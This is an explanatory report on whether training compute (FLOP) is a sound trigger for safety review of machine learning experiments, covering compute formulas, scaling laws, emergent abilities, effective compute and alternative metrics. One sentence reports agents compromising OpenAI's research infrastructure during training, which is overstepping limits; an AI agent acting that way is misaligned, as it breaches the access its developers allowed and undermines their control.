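# Training Compute as a Proxy for the Risk of a Machine Learning Experiment

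## What training compute is and how it could decide scrutiny

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine learning model. Lawmakers and AI companies use it to pick out models for extra safety checks. For example, California's SB 53 covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026). A company could apply a similar rule to its own experiments, requiring little or no review below a fixed number of operations and more review above it. Whether that is wise depends on how closely an experiment's training compute tracks the harm it could do.

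### What counts as an experiment

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, used in a fixed pattern of calculations. Training adjusts the parameters until the model does something well. A machine learning experiment is any run in which researchers train or test a model to find something out, and these runs vary enormously in size.

The largest training runs are usually pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Researchers follow its progress through the pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Post-training comes afterwards. In a fine-tuning run, the model learns from a smaller, selected set of examples. In a reinforcement learning run, it attempts a task many times, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones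 more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) credits post-training with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and harmless assistants. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on post-training.

Inference is the use of a trained model, during which its parameters stay fixed. Testing an agent is also inference. Researchers give a model a task and some tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and watch what it does. One request uses very little compute, but across a popular model's millions of users, inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Reinforcement learning combines training and inference, since the model has to generate its attempts before it can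 learn from them.

### Counting the operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication in the format computers use for numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of FLOP, which is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the unit chip makers use for speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion FLOP per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

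For a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a developer can estimate training compute from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × T

Here N is the number of parameters and T is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, which computes the model's prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction, takes about 4 FLOP because it requires two sets of derivatives, and each takes about as much work as a forward pass. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, both give this derivation.

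Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At peak speed, about 2,800 A100 chips could do this in twelve weeks, but real runs fall well short of peak. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent of peak for pretraining on a later Nvidia chip. At that rate, the same run would need three to seven times as many chips to finish in the same time.

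The formula is usually a good approximation. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compares it with a fuller count for a range of model sizes and finds little difference. The formula leaves out part of the attention calculation, in which each token draws on the tokens before it. The missing part, as a fraction of the rest, is roughly the length of the training passage divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside the model). With a width of 8,000 and passages of 8,000 tokens, that is a twelfth. With passages of 100,000 tokens, the missing part would be about as large as the rest, so the formula would give about half the true figure. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, N should count only the active ones.

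Post-training compute can be estimated in the same way. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts fine-tuning at the usual rate, multiplying the tokens by the number of passes over the examples. For reinforcement learning, it adds up a forward pass to generate the attempts, a forward pass of a reference model over them, and the training update. If the reference model is the same size and each attempt is used for one update, the total is 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 FLOP per parameter per generated token. The table applies these rates to the 70-billion-parameter model. The token counts in its last three rows are illustrative.

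| Experiment | Tokens | FLOP of the run itself | Cumulative training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 100 billion | 7 × 10^22 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 million | 4.2 × 10^19 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Test of an agent | 1 million | 1.4 × 10^17 (inference only) | 6.3 × 10^24 |

Cumulative training compute includes the FLOP already used to train the model an experiment starts from. With a review threshold of 10^24 FLOP, counting only each run's own compute would send just pretraining to review, while counting cumulative compute would send all four experiments, including a short test that trains nothing.

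Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute. They argue that the formulas linking compute to performance rest on pretraining compute, that fine-tuning typically adds about 1 percent to the total, and that developers fine-tune the same model so many times that recounting after each round would be a heavy burden. They concede that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Counting only pretraining may be a workable compromise for a law about released models. It suits a rule about experiments less well, because there the fine-tuning run is itself under review, and the size of the original pretraining run gives no information about what the new run changes. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) says developers should count all compute upstream of the final system. It also acknowledges that models that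 differ by a little fine-tuning often behave alike, though not always, so a full review of each would mostly repeat the same work.

A company can also estimate training compute by multiplying chip-hours by the chip's peak speed and by the fraction of that speed the run achieves. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every workload's chip type and hours, and for research jobs also the owner, code and datasets. They want the log for auditing how much compute goes into making AI more capable, but it would also let a company apply a FLOP threshold automatically. The achieved speed is the least certain part of the estimate. Across Denain and Wu's range of 15 to 35 percent, the result changes more than twofold, enough to put a borderline run on either side of the threshold.

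### Why sort experiments at all

Large AI companies run too many experiments to review every one in depth. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine software upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. If an in-depth review took an expert one week, reviewing 10,000 experiments would take one expert about 200 years.

Automation is increasing the number of experiments. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, had AI agents work on training a small language model, and they ran 700 experiments in two days, according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI researcher’s autonomous agents ran 700 experiments in 2 days*. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Anthropic's staff already find that running an experiment takes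 almost no human time, and the company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as its model Claude writes it.

Very large runs are rare. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts them at one or two a year for each of a few companies, so reviewers could give each one weeks of attention. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and for 22.6 and 12.3 percent at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that were never released. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. Even so, a compute threshold that covered only the final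 runs would leave a great deal of research below it.

Advocates of compute thresholds mostly want to use them as what Heim and Koessler call an initial filter. A model that crosses the threshold goes on to evaluations and a risk assessment, and the results decide which safeguards it needs. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) places a system in the highest tier that any of four criteria indicates. Training compute sets "a floor, not a ceiling", so it can raise a system's tier but never lower it. Exempting small experiments from review treats low compute as evidence of safety. That is a separate claim from saying that high compute is a reason for worry, and it is harder to support.

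### From compute to harm

The argument for a FLOP threshold is that compute predicts capability, capability predicts possible harm, and review exists to address possible harm. Heim and Koessler add loss between compute and capability, so that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Researchers have studied the link between compute and loss most closely, through fitted formulas known as scaling laws.

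Skills improve less regularly with compute than loss does. Loss can fall smoothly while a particular skill appears, or seems to appear, abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a benchmark of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Heim and Koessler reply that people often care about all-or-nothing outcomes, such as whether a calculation is right. On a few tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, at least for a time.

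Risk depends on a model's circumstances as well as its capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The same skill at finding software flaws produces different amounts of risk depending on who can use the model, how many of them want to attack something, and how quickly defenders can patch the flaws, none of which a FLOP count measures.

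Each imperfect link in the chain from compute to risk weakens the correlation between them. If, for illustration, each of the three correlations were 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and each quantity affected only the next one in the chain, the correlations would multiply in the standard linear model. Compute and risk would then correlate at about 0.51, and compute would account for roughly a quarter of the variation in risk. Heim and Koessler, who favor compute thresholds, call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

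### Misses and needless reviews

A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. A compute threshold can fail by letting a risky experiment through without review (a miss) or by sending a harmless one to the reviewers (a needless review).

Suppose a company runs 10,000 experiments in a year, of which 50 are risky. A high compute threshold sends 200 to review, including 30 of the risky ones, which leaves 20 misses and 170 needless reviews. By comparison, 200 experiments picked at random would include only one risky one on average. A lower threshold sends 2,000 to review, including 45 of the risky ones, so misses fall to 5 and needless reviews rise to 1,955. That is 120 extra reviews for each additional risky experiment caught. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss could do, and a single miss that leads to a serious accident could outweigh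 all the wasted reviewing. The example also assumes that risky experiments tend to be large. If most of them are small, lowering the threshold catches few more until nearly every experiment is sent to review.

Training compute is a crude measure of risk, but it has practical advantages over better ones. Developers choose the number of parameters and tokens before a pretraining run, so they know roughly how many FLOP it will use, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists. A compute limit is also hard to evade. A developer might get under a limit on a test score without making the model much weaker, but cutting compute while using the same methods produces a weaker model. In experiments, a developer could evade a per-run limit by splitting a long run into several short ones that each start where the last one stopped, but counting compute cumulatively across the runs prevents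 this.

### The finished model and the running experiment

An experiment can cause harm while it is running or through the model it produces. Koessler and colleagues treat starting a large training run and releasing a model as separate decisions, each with its own risk to accept or refuse. The chain from compute to capability to risk mostly concerns what the finished model will be able to do and what people will do with it.

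While an experiment runs, the danger depends on what the model can already do and what it can reach, such as the open internet, passwords or other people's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. During a large pretraining run, the model only predicts text, and the main worry is that someone steals it. That is one reason Heim and Koessler want an estimate of compute before training begins, so that strong security is in place from the start. The agent test in the table adds no training compute and produces no new model. A reviewer who looked only at what an experiment produces would therefore have nothing to examine, even if the agent had a working password to the company's servers during the test.

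## Scaling laws: the theory that links compute to capability

A reviewer can learn something about a model from its planned FLOP count before it is trained, because pretraining loss falls along a smooth curve as compute rises. Researchers can fit a scaling law to small runs and use it to forecast the loss of much larger ones.

At each position in a text it has not seen, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, and researchers average this over the whole text. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^−2, or about 14 percent.

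### From the 2020 power law to the 2022 formula

Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Their team trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The loss followed a power law:

L = (K / C)^0.050

Here C is training compute and K is a constant that depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. Under a power law, multiplying compute by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. With this exponent, ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The pattern held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, provided that the model size suited the amount of compute and text was plentiful. On other kinds of text, such as books, the loss was higher by a roughly constant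 amount but followed the same trend.

The team advised developers to use most of any extra compute to train bigger models. For ten times the compute, it recommended 5.5 times as many parameters and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers built bigger models, and by early 2022 the largest had hundreds of billions of parameters, but most of them were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

This turned out to be a poor use of compute. At the AI company DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a different formula:

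L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (the T of the compute formula). E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word can't always be guessed. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from the limited amount of training text. The team concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, and used about 20 tokens per parameter for its large model, Chinchilla.

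DeepMind's models Gopher and Chinchilla took about the same compute to train, so a rule based on FLOP would treat them alike. Gopher, the earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent.

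*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes most of the disagreement between the two teams to the 2020 team's analysis, which used very small models and left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers. The 2022 paper's published constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28) imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts its other results. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that rounding had distorted the constants and that the DeepMind team's fitting software had stopped too early, which a lead author of the original paper confirmed. The corrected constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658) bring the best ratio back to around 20 tokens per parameter.

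### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget C. Since C ≈ 6ND, a bigger model leaves room for fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β, because at that point a slightly bigger model would gain exactly as much as the lost tokens would cost. With the corrected constants, this gives

N = 0.1196 × (C/6)^0.5126

For C = 10^25, C/6 is 1.67 × 10^24, so N is about 312 billion parameters. Dividing C/6 by N gives 5.3 trillion tokens. The predicted loss is 1.8172 + 0.0485 + 0.0461, or about 1.912. The table repeats the calculation for two other budgets.

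| Training compute (FLOP) | Best model size | Best number of tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 29 billion | 0.57 trillion | 19 | 2.032 | 13.1% |
| 10^25 | 312 billion | 5.3 trillion | 17 | 1.912 | 14.8% |
| 10^26 | 1.0 trillion | 16.4 trillion | 16 | 1.880 | 15.3% |

Raising training compute from 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, to 10^26, the threshold in California's SB 53, lowers the loss by 0.032, or 1.7 percent. Most of the remaining loss is the floor E, which no amount of compute removes, but the extra compute removes about a third of the loss above that floor. The 2020 power law, which has no floor, predicts an 11 percent reduction for the same step.

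These forecasts are less certain than their three decimal places suggest. All three compute budgets are larger than that of any run used to fit the formula. With the DeepMind team's original constants, the predicted loss at 10^26 FLOP is 1.795, which differs from the forecast above by more than twice the gain from the tenfold increase in compute. *Skaling* (2026) tests an alternative formula that mostly predicts larger runs better. On the runs furthest from the fitted data, its error was about a sixth of the 2022 formula's in one test and nearly the same in another.

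A small change in loss can still matter a great deal. The corrected formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss would be about 0.026 lower than Gopher's. The measured gap on a test set of Wikipedia articles was larger, about 0.08, partly because Chinchilla also used a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). This difference of a few hundredths accompanied a 7.6-point gain on MMLU, so the table's small differences in loss don't mean that a 10^26 model is barely better than a 10^25 one.

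Judging a run by its FLOP can also overstate what it achieved. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text than it would get under the 20-token rule, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and has a predicted loss of 1.930, which a balanced run would reach with about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

The law is harder to see in small experiments. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied the settings that researchers choose before training, such as the size of each update. They found no scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each scale, but got an accurate one with 256. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random combinations came within a tenth of a bit per character of the best loss,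 compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million parameters. The FLOP count of a small run therefore indicates the loss that careful tuning could reach, and an ordinary run may do much worse. For a safety reviewer, this error is preferable to the opposite one because it overestimates the capability of small models.

### Why a predictable loss does not give predictable skills

Reviewers care about particular skills rather than low loss itself, and in 2022 these skills seemed harder to predict than loss. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend of the smaller ones. The paper collected dozens of cases from published results. On a benchmark called Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even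 the largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla, trained with roughly 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers had suggested that its design might be at fault, but Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, later succeeded without the design change they had proposed.

The training compute at which a skill appeared also differed between model families. GPT-3's arithmetic improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, but that of Google's LaMDA did not until 10^23. Wei and his co-authors warned that these thresholds were not fixed, and that better data could let a smaller training run produce the same skill.

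Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps in capability came mainly from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-token answer and a test gives credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from 3 percent to 33 percent to 77 percent. At p = 0.25 the model answers about one question in a thousand correctly, so it will usually score zero on a test of a hundred questions.

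They checked this in three ways. The GPT-3 family improved smoothly at arithmetic when partly correct answers received partial credit. Testing with many more questions showed that even the small models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

This explains many published graphs convincingly, but it is less reassuring for a reviewer deciding which experiments to examine. An attack on a computer system may need twenty steps in a row to succeed, in which case the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. The reviewer could forecast a jump in that score by measuring the success rate of each step, but a FLOP count doesn't reveal what the steps are or how often each succeeds.

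Later work has also found jumps that scoring does not explain. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss. When the training text, tokenization and architecture were held fixed, these models performed equally well on a range of tasks. This supports treating loss as an intermediate step between compute and capability. But on some tasks, performance began to rise only once the loss had fallen below a certain value, even under continuous scoring, so trends among weaker models did not predict the improvement.

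Skills can differ even between copies of one experiment. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models trained from different random starting points. Their results on an addition task fell into two clusters, even when the researchers scored each answer by its highest token loss, which is a continuous measure. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) confirms this kind of randomness on Pythia, a public family of language models, and finds that the point in training when a skill appears is also random. Loss still falls smoothly throughout training. One explanation is that a model learns many small skills, each abruptly, and their average looks smooth. If so, two runs with the same recipe, data and FLOP count can end with different skills.

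Performance on a task usually does not improve smoothly as a model's loss falls. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) went back to a well-known study of 46 tasks and sorted them by how performance changed as loss fell. Only 18 (39 percent) improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, performance was noisy, jumped, rose and fell, showed no trend or got worse. This finding depends on the models and tasks of one study, and the paper also shows that the same task can follow a predictable trend in one set-up but not in another. On a test of common-sense questions, for example, performance went up and down with scale in one research group's models and followed a clean trend in another's.

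By November 2026 the dispute had narrowed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes some reported jumps to the choice of score, but not all, since sharp changes also appear in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and inside the network during one training run. Researchers still don't know which jumps reflect a real change in how a model works.

### Effective compute

Everything so far assumes a fixed training method. Researchers keep finding better methods, which reach the same loss with fewer FLOP. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date. If new methods need a tenth of the FLOP that the old ones did, a run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP. In the worked example, it would reach a loss of 1.880 instead of 1.912.

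Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, built the idea into the 2022 formula. They replaced N and D with an effective number of parameters and an effective number of tokens, each of which grows exponentially with time:

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of the model, Y₀ is the reference year, and α′ and β′ are the rates of progress, estimated from language models published between 2012 and 2023. Effective compute is roughly 6 × N_eff × D_eff. A rate of progress fitted this way is a yearly multiplier, with estimates ranging from 3 to 60, according to *The Closing Window* (2026).

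For a threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP, the table gives the compute a developer needs in later years to match the capability that took 10^26 FLOP when the threshold was set.

| Years since the threshold was set | FLOP needed if algorithms improve 3× a year | FLOP needed if algorithms improve 60× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
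| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

At the slow rate, a model that would have needed review in the first year could be trained two years later with just over 10 percent of the threshold compute, so it would no longer need review. At the fast rate, after three years, a single A100 chip running at peak speed could train it in under three weeks. A threshold meant to catch a particular dangerous skill would therefore have to fall each year by the same factor as the compute needed to reach that skill. This doesn't apply to a threshold meant to catch the newest and strongest models, because the largest training runs have been growing too.

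The gain from algorithmic progress depends on scale, so a company can't simply multiply its FLOP counts by the latest figure for it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers alongside LSTMs, the type of language model that came before them. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target for the loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Most other improvements they tested, such as better ways of encoding word order, each cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their combined gain was less than the product of their separate gains.

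They concluded from this that algorithms have improved far more slowly at small scales than estimates for large models suggest, so a low threshold for small experiments should stay meaningful for longer than one at the frontier. But their largest model had only 29 million parameters, they extrapolated the larger gains, and they measured only pretraining loss. They add that measured progress depends on which older model is the reference, so the same history can look exponential against one and flat against another.

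*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute but lists this dependence on scale as a limitation. It adds that better algorithms may reduce the compute needed to reproduce known capabilities faster than they extend the frontier, and a single number does not separate the two effects. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure. A developer can count FLOP from a log, but to count effective FLOP it must first work out how good its new methods are, which is what an experiment testing a new method is meant to find out.

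### From falling loss to rising risk

Scaling laws describe how loss falls with compute, but concluding that risk rises with compute requires several assumptions that are not part of those laws.

A scaling law describes models trained with the same recipe, well tuned at every size. Among these models, more FLOP means lower loss, so ranking them by compute is a reasonable way to rank them by general ability. The ranking can fail when recipes differ, as it did with Chinchilla and Gopher. Many experiments inside an AI company test a change of recipe, so a company's experiments break the assumption of a shared recipe much more often than its flagship models do.

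The law also assumes one kind of data. Hoffmann and his co-authors repeated part of their study on general web text and on computer code, and in both cases the best model size still grew with roughly the square root of compute. The link between loss and skills depends more on the data. In their 2025 paper, Lourie and colleagues tested how well models trained on two different web collections could choose a sensible ending for a passage. At the same loss on web text, the two groups did equally well, but at the same loss on computer code, one group did much better than the other. The 2026 paper on small experiments relies on a finding that models with the same loss have the same capabilities, even across different architectures, but only if the pretraining data stay the same. That finding therefore doesn't apply to an experiment that changes the data.

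The third assumption is that an average over all text captures what matters. Suppose that one token in a million bears on some dangerous skill, and that training cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0.5. The average loss falls by 0.0000045, about one seven-thousandth of the difference in loss between the 10^25 and 10^26 runs in the worked example. The model could go from useless to expert at the skill with no visible change in the loss curve. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives this point theoretical support by treating learning as the gradual coverage of patterns that range from very common to very rare. In this theory, the loss above the floor is the total probability of the rare patterns that the model has not yet learned. More compute lets the model learn rarer patterns, but the loss weights each pattern by how often it occurs, not by what someone could do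 with it.

Researchers do not fully understand why the laws hold, so it is hard to say when they will stop holding. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls the reason for the power law unclear and proposes a partial explanation. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) points out that the exponents need not be universal, unlike those of a physical law, and that even the form of the equation may be an artifact of the fitting. The formulas are still useful to a developer planning the next run, who needs the trend to continue only a little further. A safety rule that exempts every experiment below a compute threshold depends on them more, because it covers many experiments unlike those used to fit the formulas.

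A smooth curve also has no natural place for a threshold. The 2022 formula, for example, doesn't change abruptly at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The abilities that Wei and colleagues listed do appear at particular amounts of compute, but these range from 8.9 × 10^19 FLOP, for eight-digit addition in a model trained to write out its working, to 2.5 × 10^24, for Word in Context, which is about 28,000 times as much. Whoever sets a threshold has to find the number by other means, such as testing models already trained at that scale.

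No scaling law predicts risk. Scaling laws use parameters, tokens and FLOP to predict loss or, less successfully, a test score. To fit a law for risk, researchers would need a measure of harm and many models that differed in compute but not in their users, safeguards or release. One small result suggests that risk does not automatically follow loss. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 text samples from Chinchilla, and an automatic classifier gave them an average toxicity score of 0.087, against 0.081 for Gopher. Chinchilla's output was therefore about as offensive as Gopher's, although Chinchilla was clearly the better model. Offensive text is a mild harm that takes little skill to produce, so the result does not show that the danger from abilities such as hacking would also stay flat.

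## Compute compared with other ways of choosing what to review

Heim and Koessler argue that compute, though crude, is better than any alternative for a first sorting of models. They say it tracks risk and is easy to measure, hard to evade, known before training and checkable by outsiders. They add that it rises with a developer's budget, so using it spares small developers. They were also answering Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere and called compute thresholds shortsighted in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024).

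### Testing the case for compute

The claim that compute tracks risk is the most important and, as Heim and Koessler admit, the most disputed. They rate how well compute tracks risk as only "medium" on a scale from low to high. The claim rests on scaling laws, and they expect the link to weaken if pretraining becomes less important to the final model's capabilities.

The argument that compute is easy to measure looks stronger. A FLOP count is a single number whose meaning doesn't change over time, while benchmarks go out of date as models improve.

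The argument that compute is hard to evade depends on developers keeping the same methods, but they can change them. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) lists several ways to derive a small model from a large one. Distillation trains the small model on the large one's outputs, pruning deletes parameters, and quantization stores them in a less precise number format. The small model keeps much of the large one's behavior with a fraction of the compute. Heim and Koessler regard better algorithms as natural progress rather than evasion, which is fair for a regulator watching an industry over several years. Inside a company, though, most experiments can start from an existing model, so a reviewer can infer little about the resulting model from a run's low FLOP count.

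Companies already estimate the compute of large runs carefully in advance, because such runs cost millions of dollars. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that people are less likely to cross a FLOP limit by accident than a limit on capability. Researchers have less reason to plan a small experiment so carefully, but the company can limit the experiment's chip-hours and stop the job at that limit.

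Outsiders can check compute because a cloud provider can count a customer's chip-hours without seeing its code, data or model design. Chip-hours alone don't show how efficiently the customer used the chips, or for what purpose. Hooker also warns that regulators may be unable to trace training spread across many owners' machines. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, replies that a company willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to risk getting caught lying to the government about it. This argument is reasonable for frontier models but doesn't apply to cheap runs.

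Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $70 million and a 10^25 run $7 million. They assume an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic. *SB 53 FAQs* similarly puts the cost of a run at California's threshold in the high tens of millions. Few startups or universities can afford that, but the protection this gives small developers fades as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the FLOP available per dollar double every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost less than $9 million after about six years. A safety bill proposed in Congress would set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 that leading models now take. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said in November 2026 that this could impose costs on smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns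 Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Heim and Koessler point out that raising a threshold to spare small developers means accepting more risk, because cheaper chips do not make a 10^25 model any less capable.

At the same price, the fine-tuning run described earlier, at 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, would cost about $30, and the reinforcement learning run about $50,000. A week of expert review would cost far more than the fine-tuning run. This is a good reason to keep reviews of small experiments cheap, but it is not evidence that small experiments are safe.

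### How far two honest counts can differ

After a run, a developer can check its compute estimate against logs of what the chips did, including crashes and restarts. The developer still has to decide which operations to count, and Heim and Koessler acknowledge that no standard method exists for this.

Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example spent 14 percent as much compute on post-training as on pretraining, the highest share Heim and Koessler knew of in 2024 apart from one small robotics model. Suppose also that a 400-billion-parameter model generated a trillion tokens of the smaller model's training text, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and that the developer abandoned a first attempt a third of the way through.

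| What the developer counts | FLOP added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Post-training | 0.9 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Generating synthetic text | 0.8 × 10^24 | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| Abandoned first attempt | 2.1 × 10^24 | 1.01 × 10^25 |

Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used for pretraining. The EU's AI Act also counts the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data. A developer could argue either way about whether to count the abandoned attempt, which contributed nothing to the final parameters but may have taught the team how to train them. The full total is 60 percent higher than the pretraining figure and just over the Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations.

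Number formats also make compute counts ambiguous. Many developers now store and process parameters in low-precision formats, including integers. Hooker notes that the EU's threshold mentions only floating-point operations, so a developer might not count integer operations. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which first used the 10^26 figure, counted both kinds equally, although a low-precision operation usually contributes less to a model's performance. Estimates from chip time can differ even more, because a developer that assumed its chips ran at peak speed would overstate the total several times.

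Heim and Koessler think the exact method of counting compute is not critical, because the compute used for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. A 60 percent difference between two counts amounts to about four months of growth. This argument holds for a threshold aimed at the newest frontier models.

Training compute doesn't work as a measure for experiments that reuse a model, because it has two correct values. The fine-tuning run's cumulative training compute is 150,000 times the compute of the run itself. Hooker points out that developers often continue training a model that someone else released, so they may not know the earlier total. She also asks how to count an ensemble, in which a developer trains several models separately and combines them only when they are in use. Its training compute could be that of one model or of all of them. A company can settle these questions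 for its own experiments by choosing a convention, but the choice between the run's own compute and cumulative compute will probably have more effect on which experiments get reviewed than the exact threshold does.

### Other possible triggers

Heim and Koessler rated eleven possible metrics, and the table shows their ratings for six. The last row applies their scale to a developer's revenue or spending, which they did not rate. The ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and Heim and Koessler call theirs a first pass.

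| Trigger | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to evade | Known before training | Outsiders can check | Rises with training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High | High |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High | Medium to high |
| Amount and quality of data | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Yes | Medium to high | Medium to high |
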